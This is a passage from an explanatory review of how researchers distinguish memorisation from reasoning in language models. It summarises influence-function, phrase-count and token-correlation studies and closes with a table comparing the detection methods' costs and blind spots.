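Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its loss on the document, and f is the log probability of the answer being studied. The last factor gives the direction in which the loss on the document rises, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. H measures how sharply the total training loss curves, which limits how far the parameters move. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the answer's log probability. For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute and has to be approximated.

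Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they ranked a sample of five million documents for 80 questions per model, half factual and half simple mathematics.

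For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to the individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents that were not among the most influential. They counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents. For the question (7 − 4) × 7, for example, one document could contain 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21.

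The influential documents often showed a procedure instead. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, they included code and textbook exercises with the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which had different numbers.

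This is good evidence that the models were not looking up answers to these questions, but weaker evidence that they used a general procedure. The slope questions all follow one template, and a model that had learned only that template would also draw on documents showing the formula. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside their sample might have had more influence, though they think this unlikely. They also left out the fine-tuning data. In a separate check, they removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents, so the estimates track real effects.

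### Comparing probabilities with phrase counts

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to check whether a model favours answers that were common in its pretraining data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, matched phrases in questions with related phrases in their answers and counted how often each pair appeared in the same document. For example, if "capital of France" appeared in 1,000 documents and "Paris" in 800 of those, the estimated probability of "Paris" would be 0.8. They then computed the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities from Pythia, an open family of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

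| Task | Correlation with phrase counts | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Strongest, above 0.35 | Rises |
| Knowledge questions in MMLU | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| Reasoning questions in MMLU | Generally weaker | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | – |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorisation for factual questions and on generalisation for reasoning. The result for trivia is convincing, and their influence estimates support it. We learn little from the result for mathematics, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems and so can't show how a capable model solves them.

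In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a more capable model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, which solved 82.0% of GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell to 25.6% when they rewrote the numbers in less common forms, such as decimals or binary. For each token in a reasoning step, they took the 20 most likely candidates and correlated each candidate's probability with how often it occurred near the relevant words in the pretraining data.

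These correlations were higher for the mathematical tasks than for counting or capitalising words. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A model can generate each next word partly from familiar sequences and still reach an answer that was rare in its training data. The correct steps had the higher correlations on ordinary problems, but the wrong steps did on the unusual versions, which suggests that the model was using familiar sequences that no longer fitted.

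Li and colleagues found that the words immediately before a wrong token had the highest of three correlations in up to 67% of cases. They overstate this finding when they attribute the errors to those words, because a correlation doesn't show what caused a mistake. The scores are still of some use for finding wrong tokens. On GSM8K problems and their variants, the token with the highest score in a faulty step was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token picked at random.

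### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | The generator and the model's answers | Low | Poor performance on new instances | Which items the model stored; shortcuts that work throughout the process |
| Overlap search | Training data | High for the first search, then low | Copies, and reworded items if the search compares meaning | Whether the model stored or used them |
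| Counterfactual memorisation | Training data and the means to retrain | Hundreds or thousands of training runs | The effect of training on one item | Items with duplicates; anything learned in earlier training |
| Influence estimates | Training data and the model's parameters | Up to that of pretraining, for one question | Documents that probably made an answer likelier | Documents outside the sample |
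| Correlation with phrase counts | Training data and token probabilities | Moderate once an index exists | Answers that follow common phrases | Whether the phrases caused the answer |
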